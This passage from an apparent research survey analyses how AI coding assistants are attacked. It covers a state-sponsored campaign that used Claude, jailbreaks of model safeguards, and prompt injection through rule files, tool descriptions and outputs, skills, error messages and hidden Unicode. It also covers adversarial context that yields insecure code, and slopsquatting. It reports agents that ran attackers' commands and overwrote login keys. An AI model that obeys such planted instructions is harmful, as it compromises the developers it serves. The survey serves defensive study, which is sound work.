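Several of Anthropic's claims are open to dispute. The company names no victims, does not explain how it identified the group as Chinese and state-sponsored, and publishes no network addresses or file signatures that outsiders could use to check its account. Its best-known figure, that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, depends heavily on what one counts. The humans' share was only about 3% to 5% when measured by the working times in Anthropic's two detailed examples. But the humans chose the targets and made every decision to escalate, so one could equally describe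 Claude as doing the labour in an operation that they ran.

If Anthropic's account is broadly right, the case still shows that a false job description and a division of labour were enough to turn a safety-trained commercial product against real organisations. Refusals did not end the campaign. Anthropic noticed it because the activity went on for so long, and some intrusions had already succeeded by then.

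### Safeguards around the model

Developers start by training the model to refuse, and a company that builds on another developer's model can add its own instructions. Saha and colleagues told their agent to check both the request and the workspace for possible harm before starting work. On the unfinished projects, compliance fell by 19 to 43 points for four of the five models tested and hardly changed for Qwen3.

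Wu and colleagues derived more detailed rules from known attacks and put them in the system prompt. Requests to execute harmful commands then succeeded 43.6% of the time, down from 67.4%, and average malware severity fell from 3.37 to 0.58. The agents declined only 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds. When the attacker adopted a false persona, the rules still worked well against requests to write malware but less well against requests to execute harmful commands. The researchers did not test attackers who had tailored their wording to get around the rules.

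Classifiers add a second layer of defence that does not depend on the model's own judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a two-stage classifier. A probe monitors the model's internal state during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained this second model on harmful exchanges and automatically generated attacks, with extra weight on long agent sessions.

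Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a range it calls the safety margin. The margin is meant to ensure that a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material of little use to an attacker.

Account monitoring is the defense most likely to catch an attack split into parts, because it can examine many sessions together, but it tends to work after the fact. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the GTG-1002 operation and banning accounts as it found them, then began developing systems for earlier detection.

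Finally, a developer can restrict who gets the strongest capabilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Opus 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts, although the simulation had no human defenders. Anthropic rates its Mythos models as even better at writing exploits. In June 2026 it released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement for the September release.

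### How well the safeguards hold

Outside testers have rarely broken through these combined layers. SC Media reports that a private bug bounty for Fable 5's safeguards received 2,000 submissions but found no jailbreaks. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known techniques, and the model complied with none of the partner's single-message requests for attack planning, exploits or evasion of defences. Some other testers succeeded, including Trajectory Labs, which got an older model, Opus 4.8, to exploit a Firefox vulnerability with Fable's safeguards in place. This took five days' work with custom software.

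The results for Opus 5 are similar. Trajectory Labs completed one of the assigned attack tasks in roughly 100 hours, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work easily on other tasks. 10a Labs failed after about 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker failed with 150 attempts per task. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic hired the testers and published their results, and a state-sponsored group could spend far more than 100 hours.

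Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. By the time the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks this method in over 99% of cases.

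Anthropic considers the bypass minor. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, that includes this kind of comparison. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools rates 0, regardless of the other factors.

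Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have been serious, but today any scanner can detect it. The rule is reasonable for one old bug but more doubtful for general hacking ability, because a jailbreak would be rated less severe as rival models improved, even though an attacker could do just as much damage with it.

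### The cost to legitimate researchers

Fable 5's safeguards block penetration testing, bug bounty work and exploit development for general users. Anthropic acknowledges that these are part of security professionals' daily work and says it will block them until it has better ways to restrict access to people it knows are legitimate. It prohibits some other techniques outright, including those for evading antivirus software, though it concedes that defenders use them regularly. The classifiers also stop a large fraction of requests in its "low-risk" category, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems.

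Anthropic says the new classifier, introduced in response to the Amazon bypass, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so it affects ordinary programmers too. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which answers instead.

Opus 5 reversed some of this in July 2026. It lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic reports that it blocks far less defensive coding than Fable 5 while catching nearly as many harmful requests. It still blocks searching compiled binaries for vulnerabilities. Binaries are the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships. Anthropic's reason is that attackers usually lack the source code, but the block also affects independent researchers, who usually lack the source code for the other companies' products they study.

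Researchers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts blocks on bug bounty hunting and vulnerability research. The program addresses false claims to be a security professional more directly than refusal training can, because applicants have to identify themselves to Anthropic instead of just stating a role in the chat. For penetration testing, however, Anthropic offers the exemption to enterprise customers, which seems to leave out testers who work alone.

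## How text in a project or tool takes over an assistant

Verifying users' identities does not prevent indirect injection, because the user is the victim and has asked for nothing improper. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested such injections on Cursor and GitHub Copilot using their AIShellJack framework.

### From planted text to command

The attacker adds an instruction to a rule file like those developers share online. The instruction is to read the file that controls which keys allow remote login to the computer, then overwrite it with the same contents, supposedly to check that it is writable. A developer imports the rule file and gives the agent the ordinary task of refactoring the project (reorganising the code without changing what it does). The agent loads the rule file, treats the planted instruction as a project requirement, and works out the necessary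 commands itself.

Liu and colleagues tried this with five combinations of editor and model, and four overwrote the login file. Three of those four made a temporary copy first. The fifth combination, Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not follow the instruction and only installed some packages. Writing the same contents back does no harm, but an attacker who substituted their own key could log in at any time.

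In a similar test, Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro told the developer before acting that it would begin with the debugging task "as per your instructions". Its message described the change as sensitive and asked the developer to review the commands, but the model still treated the attacker's instruction as the developer's. With auto-approval on, the commands would run before anyone could review them.

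In Liu and colleagues' formal definition, a developer instructs an agent to complete a coding task. The agent works on a codebase and also draws on external resources, such as rule files, copied repositories and MCP servers. An attacker embeds a payload in those resources. It is a prompt injection if the payload causes the agent to run unauthorised terminal commands while completing the task.

The attacker changes only *R*, and *I* can be innocent. This definition is narrower than indirect injection in general because it requires a terminal command. It excludes cases where an assistant follows a planted instruction to write a backdoor into the code but runs no terminal command.

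### The AIShellJack study

The attacks come from Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of small tests that companies use to check whether their security software detects known attack techniques. Liu and colleagues turned its Linux tests into 314 payloads covering 70 MITRE ATT&CK techniques. Most payloads only describe a goal, such as creating a new user, and leave the agent to find the right command. The researchers removed words like "adversary" and "steal" from the descriptions, since a real attacker would avoid them.

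The researchers paired each of five popular rule files with a real open-source project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. In each run, a program opened the editor, loaded the project and the poisoned rule file, asked the agent to refactor the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands that followed. They tested Cursor, set to choose its own model, with all 314 payloads in all five projects. On one project, written in TypeScript, they also tested Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both editors. Altogether there were nine sets of 314 runs, or 2,826 runs.

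The attack success rate here is the share of runs in which the agent executed a command that matched the payload's purpose. The rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects when Cursor chose the model. The next table gives the outcomes for the TypeScript project, excluding the few runs in which the agent started the attack but did not finish it.

| Editor and model | Ran the attacker's command | Ran no commands | Ran only ordinary commands |
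|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice | 83.4% | 12.1% | 4.5% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 24.8% | 8.0% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% | 26.8% | 21.3% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 11.5% | 44.9% |

Differences of a few percentage points mean little. The paper's text gives 76.8% for Cursor with Gemini, and the outcomes for Cursor with Claude add up to nearly 104%.

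The gap between the editors is much larger than that. Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so the software around the model must also affect the result. Liu and colleagues couldn't see inside either product to find out how. Copilot with Gemini mostly avoided the attacks by continuing with ordinary commands, which looks more like missing the payload than refusing it.

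By ATT&CK category, attacks succeeded most often for initial access (93.3%) and discovery (91.1%) and least often for exfiltration (55.6%). Privilege escalation reached 71.5% and credential access 68.2%. The initial access rate is based on only three payloads and the exfiltration rate on nine, each tried once in each of five projects. Between two and seven of the nine exfiltration payloads succeeded, depending on the project, so the lower rate does not show that assistants are good at protecting data. The discovery rate is based on 56 payloads, but some of them are requests for things a developer might want anyway, such as a list of environment variables.

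In their survey, Maloyan and Namiot wrongly present the study's figures of 84% and 41% as results for different categories of attack. The 84% is the highest result for a project, and the 41% is the lowest for a combination of editor and model.

### What the success rates depend on

Liu and colleagues took 20 of the payloads, all designed to collect data, and varied one thing at a time in Cursor. Changing the developer's request made little difference. Between 15 and 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded, even when the developer asked for something unrelated and didn't mention the rule file.

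The wording around the payload mattered far more. The main experiment used a heading that labeled the task a mandatory first step and a short phrase that gave debugging as its purpose.

| Framing of the payload | Successful attacks out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory heading and debugging explanation | 15 |
| Mandatory heading only | 17 |
| Debugging explanation only | 0 |
| Minimal context | 1 |
| Both, at a different place in the file | 19 |

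The attacks therefore worked because of their commanding tone, and the excuse was unnecessary. This fits what Ye and colleagues found about models judging text by its style. The 41% to 84% range also reflects this particular framing as much as it reflects Cursor and Copilot. A less skilled attacker could have failed almost every time, and a more skilled one might have done better, since these payloads used no hidden characters or other disguises.

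The study's set-up favours the attacker because auto-approval was on and no commands were blocked, so the results don't apply to a developer who reads every command before allowing it. To get round such a developer, Liu and colleagues changed the payload to ask for the harmful command inside the project's main program file. In 277 of 314 tests, the agent produced a file containing the attacker's pattern. A developer who later ran the program would run the command too, but no developers took part, so nobody knows how many would have spotted the command.

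The automatic scoring was also lenient. It counted a run as a success if what the agent ran included at least 20% of the parts of the expected command, or any part other than routine set-up. Two of the researchers checked 339 runs by hand and found the scoring 99.1% accurate at identifying attacks. They also found that 89.6% of the successes had fully carried out the intended action. If that proportion holds for all the successes, the rate of full success ranged from about 37% to 75%, rather than 41% to 84%.

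Each test ran only once, nearly every run used the same refactoring request, and the models and editors date from mid-2025. *Trojan Horse* (2026) describes a more varied benchmark, in which each test is a complete repository derived from a real open-source project and the task comes from that project's issues and change history.

### Tool descriptions

Tool poisoning means planting an instruction in a tool's description. A rule file has to be imported into each project, whereas many agents load the description of every connected tool at the start of every session. The planted instruction can therefore take effect even if the user never needs the tool.

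A malicious tool description competes for influence over the agent with the system prompt, the user's request and the descriptions of all the other tools. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for wording that makes the agent run the attacker's command whatever the user asks. The attacker first obtains the agent's system prompt, which has often been leaked online. A language model uses the prompt to write a tool description in the style of the product's own tools. A judge model then scores how close the agent came to running the command, and the first model rewrites the description to fix whatever went wrong, for up to 20 rounds.

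The researchers used leaked prompts to build simulated versions of Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, Copilot and Trae, all running Claude 4 Sonnet. In these simulations, descriptions refined on eight sample requests succeeded in 87% of tests on average. In the real products, they succeeded in about 50% on average, with a high of 72% in Trae. Handwritten descriptions from earlier work succeeded in 50% of tests in simulation but only 2% in the real products, so simulated agents can greatly overstate how practical an attack is.

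The method works much better when the attacker knows the system prompt. With only two sample requests, it succeeded 70% of the time when the attacker had the full prompt and 20% without it. A related but inexact version found online gave 71%, which suggests that vendors gain little from keeping the latest version secret once an older one has leaked. The descriptions transferred less well between models, and average success fell to 26% when the simulated agents ran GPT-5, Grok-4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Claude.

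Xie and colleagues took their test requests from a collection of general chatbot conversations. This is a good way to show that the attack doesn't depend on what the user wants, but the results are weaker evidence about long programming sessions, where the model must also attend to a lot of project text.

### Tool output

An attacker who controls a tool controls both its description and the results it returns. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses both. The attacker first uses the description to get the agent to call the tool, for example by presenting it as a required initialisation step. The result then contains an instruction to download and run a program. The researchers reason that a model gives more weight to a result it has just requested than to a description it loaded earlier.

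To tailor the attack, the researchers also extracted system prompts, using a tool that requires several inputs, one of which is labelled as the system prompt. Models that refuse to reveal their instructions in conversation often copy them into this field, apparently because they treat it as filling in a form. The method recovered more than any rival method in 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model.

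The combined attack worked on the older versions of all six products tested, in 20% to 100% of attempts depending on the product and model. Putting the same instructions entirely in the tool description usually failed. Later tests on newer versions gave very different results. In this table, each figure is based on up to ten attempts:

| Newer version of | What the model sees at the start | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
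|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Full tool descriptions | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Windsurf | Full tool descriptions | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Cursor | Tool names only | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Code | Tool names only | 0% | 0% | Not offered |

Xie and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that hiding the full descriptions is the decisive defence and that better models are useful but insufficient. Sonnet 4.6 was enough by itself in these tests, since it never ran the command even in Cline or Windsurf, which still show the model every description. Hiding the descriptions stopped the attack in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, which had run the command in 70% of attempts before the redesign. It was only a partial defence in Cursor, where the attack still sometimes worked with Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

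Some of the zeros may be due to chance, since an attack that works 10% of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one case out of three. The user in these tests also asked for a maze game, which has nothing to do with the attacker's tool, so an agent that saw only the tool's name had no reason to load its description. If the tool were useful, the agent would presumably load its poisoned description sooner or later. Copilot is missing from the newer tests because GitHub had suspended new individual subscriptions, so the paper's claim to have hijacked all six products applies only to the older versions.

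### Skills

Skills often contain scripts as well as instructions, and the agent is meant to follow those instructions.

Even so, writing a malicious command openly into a skill rarely works. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillJect* that this failed every time with all ten models they tried. They therefore put the harmful code in a helper script and rewrote the instructions to make running the script look like a required first step in using the skill. One agent writes the poisoned skill, a second uses it for an ordinary task, and a third checks whether the script ran. If it did not, the first agent revises the instructions but not the script. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is old and weak by current standards, did the revising.

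In Claude Code, the resulting skills succeeded in 80.7% of tests on average across four models. The rate ranged from 47.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.2% for GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In a smaller test of newer models, DeepSeek-V4-flash ran the script 95.8% of the time, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each ran it less than 30% of the time.

The result for Sonnet 4.6 stands out because the attack through tool output never succeeded against the same model, also in Claude Code. One likely reason is that the tool output contained instructions to download and run an unknown program, which looks suspicious, whereas the skill contained instructions to run a set-up script already in the package. A good agent should follow a skill's set-up instructions. To protect a developer from a poisoned skill, as from any other malicious software package, a model would have to read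 the script and understand what it does, because distrusting outside instructions isn't enough.

Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the helper script ran, even if it would have achieved nothing. For example, a sandbox without network access might still have prevented a theft. Their comparison with an earlier set of handmade attacks is more informative because it used the same skills and scripts and changed only the instructions. Success rose from 32.3% to 69.1%, so the wording mattered a great deal here too.

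It is less clear how often real attackers get the wording right. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 public skills. But when Jia and colleagues collected malicious skills from public sources and ran them, the agents refused or ignored most of the planted instructions. Fewer malicious skills would therefore work today than are in circulation. Automated rewriting could quickly make more of them work, since a skill tuned on GLM-4.7 alone still succeeded 35.8% of the time on Sonnet 4.6.

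### Issues, file names and error messages

The attacks above depend on a developer installing something. To put malicious instructions in an issue (a bug report or request on a site such as GitHub), an attacker only needs an account. An agent assigned to fix a bug can't ignore the report, because the report describes the bug. According to *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the IssueTrojanBench benchmark covers malicious instructions in issues and related project text, and two other studies, AWI and GitInject, cover the same threat in automated workflows that process issues and proposed changes.

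Almost any other text can carry an attacker's instructions too. Liu and colleagues list a flaw in Windsurf, which added file names to the model's prompt, so an instruction in a file name could lead to data theft. In older versions of Cursor, an instruction on a web page could make the agent run commands without approval.

Fu and colleagues studied text that is created only after the agent has started working. In large projects, one team often runs a backend service (the part of an application that stores and processes data) and another team builds on it. An attacker who controls the backend can make it return an error message containing a false repair procedure, which the other team's agent reads while testing its own code. The backend has the authority to report its own errors but not to direct changes to files on someone else's machine, and the agent tends to miss this distinction.

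To find out how much the timing matters, they placed identical text in three locations and told the agent to look there each time. The table shows the success rates for three attacks, with 15 attempts at each:

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log of the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error returned by the backend | 93.3% | 97.8% |

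This is strong evidence that a model's response depends on where it finds an instruction, but weaker evidence that static text is safe. The sample payloads in the paper read like error messages from a test, so they would seem out of place in a document, which may explain part of the difference. Rule files are also static, and Liu and colleagues' payloads were very successful there. A more plausible reading of both results is that an injection works best when it looks like an instruction that belongs where the model finds it.

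In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues tested ten attacks on a simple research agent running five different models, using versions of a small to-do application in four programming languages. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). Commercial agents resisted more of the attacks, but the success rate was still 61.3% in Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

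Both products blocked every attempt at two of the attacks, one that loosened file permissions and one that added a login key. When the researchers replaced the explicit commands with a vaguer description of the same goal, those attacks succeeded in 33% to 47% of attempts. The products had apparently been reacting partly to the wording of dangerous commands, as some models do when they refuse requests for malware.

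An injection from a live source can also repeat. In one attack, the error message contained an instruction to rebuild and test 100 times, and agents that complied used about 12 million tokens on average for a job that normally takes 6,000. The victim pays for those tokens, even though nothing is stolen. In another attack, the agent copied the malicious instruction into a new test file, and a fresh agent that ran the file copied it again. The chain reached its planned length of five agents with all three models tested. The researchers had each new agent run the previous agent's file, so the result shows that an injection can spread, but not that it would spread far in normal work.

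The percentages in these studies don't show which entry point is the most dangerous. Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a script ran, while Fu and colleagues required the final result, such as a fake key arriving at a test server. The attacks also require different kinds of access. Taking over a company's backend is much harder than publishing a skill, and someone who has done it can already cause serious damage without an AI agent.

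### The Amazon Q extension incident

On 17 July 2025, Amazon released a version of its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, that contained a destructive prompt. The prompt was in version 1.84.0 of the assistant's extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, which had more than 964,000 installations. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), someone who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had proposed a change to the extension's public repository on 13 July and had then obtained administrator credentials.

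In *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, reported that an access token in the extension's automated build system had overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and the release process included that code automatically.

JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line tool and prompt it for commands to wipe the computer and the user's cloud resources. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the prompt described this as cleaning the system. The targets included local files, stored data, virtual servers and user accounts.

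None of this happened, because the attacker's code contained a syntax error and couldn't run. AWS reports that the code made no changes to any customer's environment. The company replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version, 1.85.0.

News coverage called this a prompt injection, but it was closer to conventional malware that used the victim's own coding agent as a component. It fits the definition of prompt injection poorly because the planted code would have given the model the prompt as a direct request, so the model would not have mistaken a stranger's text for part of a task. The attacker had also changed the product itself, which none of Maloyan and Namiot's three levels of outside attacker covers.

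An attacker who can run code on a machine could delete the files directly, but using the agent might have advantages. The agent can work out what each user has and look for cloud accounts that a fixed script would miss. A few sentences of English may also attract less attention in a code review than a list of deletion commands. It is unknown whether Amazon Q would have followed the prompt, because the syntax error kept the prompt from reaching it.

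Amazon Q was also vulnerable to the more usual kind of attack. In October 2025, AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that the security blog Embrace The Red had described prompt injection problems in Amazon Q and in Kiro, another Amazon coding product. The attack required a developer to have an open chat session in which the agent searched or displayed a malicious file. The agent could run the search and display commands without asking the developer first.

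## How adversarial context produces insecure code

An attacker can get the assistant to write a weakness or a backdoor into the code the developer asked for, without having it run anything suspicious. The developer may then accept and ship that code. Assistants also write insecure code when nobody is attacking them, so measuring the effect of an attack requires comparing how often they do so with and without it.

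### Insecure code without an attacker

The insecure-code test in the 2023 version of CyberSecEval depends on the Insecure Code Detector, a static analyser (a program that examines code without running it). Its 189 rules cover eight programming languages and 50 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. Each rule describes a risky pattern, such as a C function that copies text without checking that it fits, so the detector finds bad practice that may not be exploitable.

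Bhatt and colleagues first ran the detector over open-source code to find insecure code written by human programmers. They turned each instance into a prompt, either by giving the tested model the ten preceding lines to continue or by having a language model describe the code as a programming task. They then ran the detector on the answers. On average, the seven models wrote insecure code 30% of the time.

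To check the detector, the researchers labelled 50 answers per language by hand and found a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. The same correction as for the compliance rate gives:

true rate ≈ 0.30 × 0.96 / 0.79 ≈ 0.36

That 36% applies only to places where a person had already gone wrong, so it says little about code in general.

Bhatt and colleagues also concluded that better coding models write more insecure code, which is doubtful because they measured code quality by how closely an answer resembled the original, insecure code. A model that copied that code exactly would score perfectly on quality and fail on security. CodeLlama-34b-instruct, which they call the most capable coding model they tested, failed only 25% of the time, less than the average.

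Newer benchmarks run the code and attack it. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. They removed the vulnerable code from a project, sometimes just a function and sometimes thousands of lines, and asked an agent to write it again from a description that never mentions security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack still succeeded against it. The six agents, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%, with Fable 5 at the top. At least 65% of each agent's working solutions therefore failed a security test.

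The difference between the results doesn't mean that models have become worse since 2023, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and different definitions of failure. Wu and colleagues also deliberately favoured difficult vulnerabilities, and some of their tasks depend on a security policy that the description leaves out. The agents almost never got these tasks right, although a developer who knew the policy could have given it to them.

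Other recent studies also found that AI models often write insecure code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, reports that the BaxBench benchmark's attacks succeed against around half of the programs that work correctly. In SusVibes, another benchmark, most of the agents' working solutions were insecure despite hints about the vulnerability in the request. *SecureForge* (2026) found that leading models write insecure code even when a user asks for secure code, although better system prompts reduced the rate of weaknesses by up to 48%.

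### Hidden instructions in rule files

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack that Pillar Security named the Rules File Backdoor. The attacker has to get a developer to adopt a rule file, for example by sharing it on a forum, putting it in a project template or proposing it as a contribution to a popular project. The planted instruction in this attack concerns the code that the assistant writes, although rule files can also make an agent run commands.

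The attacker hides the instruction in a project file using invisible Unicode characters, which a model can read but an editor doesn't display. The attacker presents the malicious addition as a security requirement and tells the assistant not to mention it. In Karliner's demonstration, a developer asked Cursor for a simple web page. The page loaded a script from the attacker's site, and Cursor's reply didn't mention it. Karliner showed the same attack in Copilot. The poisoned file often survives when somebody copies the project to start their own.

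Karliner gives no success rate and reports no tests of the resulting code. Nothing but the attack would lead an assistant to load a script from that site, so the rate without an attack must be close to zero. The demonstrations therefore prove that the attack can work, but not how often. An extra script would probably not break the page, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal it.

The claim that the attack bypasses code review is overstated, because the hidden characters conceal the instruction but not the script, which is plainly visible in the finished page's code. A subtler instruction, such as one to prefer a weak encryption method, would be harder to catch because the resulting code would look like a careless programmer's mistake.

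Cursor told Pillar Security that users were responsible for the risk. GitHub initially said that users were also responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions, but in May 2025 it began to display a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning helps people who view the file there, but it doesn't flag instructions written in ordinary text, which can go unnoticed in a long rule file that nobody reads.

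### Harmless changes elsewhere in the project

An attacker can also influence an assistant without giving it any instructions, because assistants imitate the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on identical tasks and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. When agents built new web applications next to unrelated insecure ones, the share of working, secure results fell by only 3.4 points compared with having no neighbouring application. Telling the agents to be careful reduced the imitation but did not stop it.

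Sun and colleagues studied accidental flaws, but they note that deliberately planted ones would exploit the same mechanism. To plant them, an attacker would first have to get visibly insecure code into the project. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that avoids this step. The attacker is a contributor with permission to change the project's code, and makes only changes that preserve its behaviour, such as renaming a variable. The assistant later picks up the modified code as context for somebody else's request. All seven assistants the researchers surveyed gather such context automatically, and none lets the developer view or limit it.

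In a demonstration against GitHub Copilot, the attacker dropped one word from the name of a shared setting. When another developer then asked for a search feature, Copilot wrote a database query that was open to SQL injection, although it had written a safe query when the setting had its original name. The researchers believe GitHub has since fixed this particular case.

Finding a name that works takes a lot of trial and error. The attacker recreates the victim's set-up and tests renamings on the model. If the model outputs confidence scores for its answers, the attacker can combine the renamings that lower those scores most, since low-confidence answers are more likely to contain mistakes.

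Štorek and colleagues tested an adversarial-context attack on eight models with CWEval, a benchmark that has separate tests for function and security. They considered only tasks that the model solved correctly without an attack, and counted the attack as successful if the resulting code passed every functional test but failed a security test. The success rate averaged 52.26%, with 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for GPT-4.1.

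The unattacked rate on these tasks is zero, also by definition, which makes the rise look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Without an attack, the models solved 36% to 52% of all the tasks. If the attack spoils about 52% of those, it raises the rate across the whole benchmark by roughly 19 to 27 percentage points. The figures also appear to come from only about 25 tasks, which would leave 9 to 13 solved tasks per model.

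Attacks took about 3,000 to 6,000 queries on average, and each was tuned to one task, so the attacker has to predict what the victim will ask for. The prompts also told the model to follow the naming conventions of the surrounding code, which probably helped the attacker. However, the surrounding code in the tests was short and mostly irrelevant to the task, and real projects would give an attacker more code to use.

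### Comments that the developer never sees

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024) describes INSEC, an attack on tools that complete code as the developer types. The attacker must control what the tool sends to the model, which the researchers achieved with a malicious editor plug-in. The plug-in alters the Copilot extension so that every request includes a short comment just above the line to be completed. This comment never appears on the developer's screen.

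To find an effective comment, the researchers started with several kinds of candidate, including one that implies the program has already cleaned its input. They randomly replaced parts of each candidate, kept the versions that produced insecure completions most often, and repeated the process. Most of the final comments are strings of words and symbols that are meaningless to a person. Tuning a comment for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, an OpenAI model, cost less than six dollars per type of weakness.

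The researchers covered 16 types of weakness in five languages and used CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, to identify insecure completions. These are their average results for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct:

| Inserted comment | Insecure completions | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | |
| Tuned on StarCoder-3B | 55% | 33 points |
| Tuned on CodeLlama-7B | 59% | 37 points |
| Tuned on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct itself | 73% | 51 points |

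The last column is the attacked rate minus the unattacked rate. In the bottom row it is 73 − 22 = 51, so of every 100 completions, about 22 would have been insecure anyway and the attacker is responsible for another 51. Treating the full 73% as the attack's effect would overstate it by more than 40%. The middle rows show that an attacker could do much of the work of developing the attack on a freely available model and still raise a commercial model's rate of insecure completions by over 30 percentage points.

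The attack hardly affected how GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot performed on a separate set of ordinary programming problems, and the other models lost less than 22% of their usual passes. A developer would therefore have little reason to suspect the tool. But Jenko and colleagues did not run functional tests on the insecure completions, so some of the 73% may not have worked. Their evidence is weaker than that of Štorek and colleagues, who required each insecure program to pass its tests.

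A malicious plug-in can already run commands on the developer's machine. Using it to make the assistant write insecure code also puts a weakness in the product, which exposes the product's users and remains after the developer removes the plug-in. The researchers tested models from 2024 or earlier and left coding agents to future work.

### Invented package names

Most programs rely on packages, which are ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and upload malware under it, an attack known as slopsquatting. The attacker needs only an email address, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

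Unlike the other attacks, this one puts nothing in the assistant's context, so the model makes the mistake at the same rate with or without an attacker. If nobody has registered the package name, the installation fails and the developer notices. Once an attacker registers it, the installation succeeds, and the malware can run during installation, before the developer has tested anything.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected nearly 200,000 answers from five models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions named packages that did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one. The earlier study it was modelled on found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. So the best models have barely improved, although DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model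 in the new test, now does about as well as the commercial ones.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Few people seem to be doing this yet. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and Churilov confirmed malware in only one. Researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the others to protect people. If the models suggest registered names about as often as the rest, only 2 to 4 answers in 10,000 would include one, but an attacker who registered the most commonly invented names could exceed that rate. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

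Churilov tested models without tools. An agent with tools could check that a package exists before installing it, but this check would miss invented names that are already registered. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for invented packages and found that half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

### Whether review and static analysis catch the result

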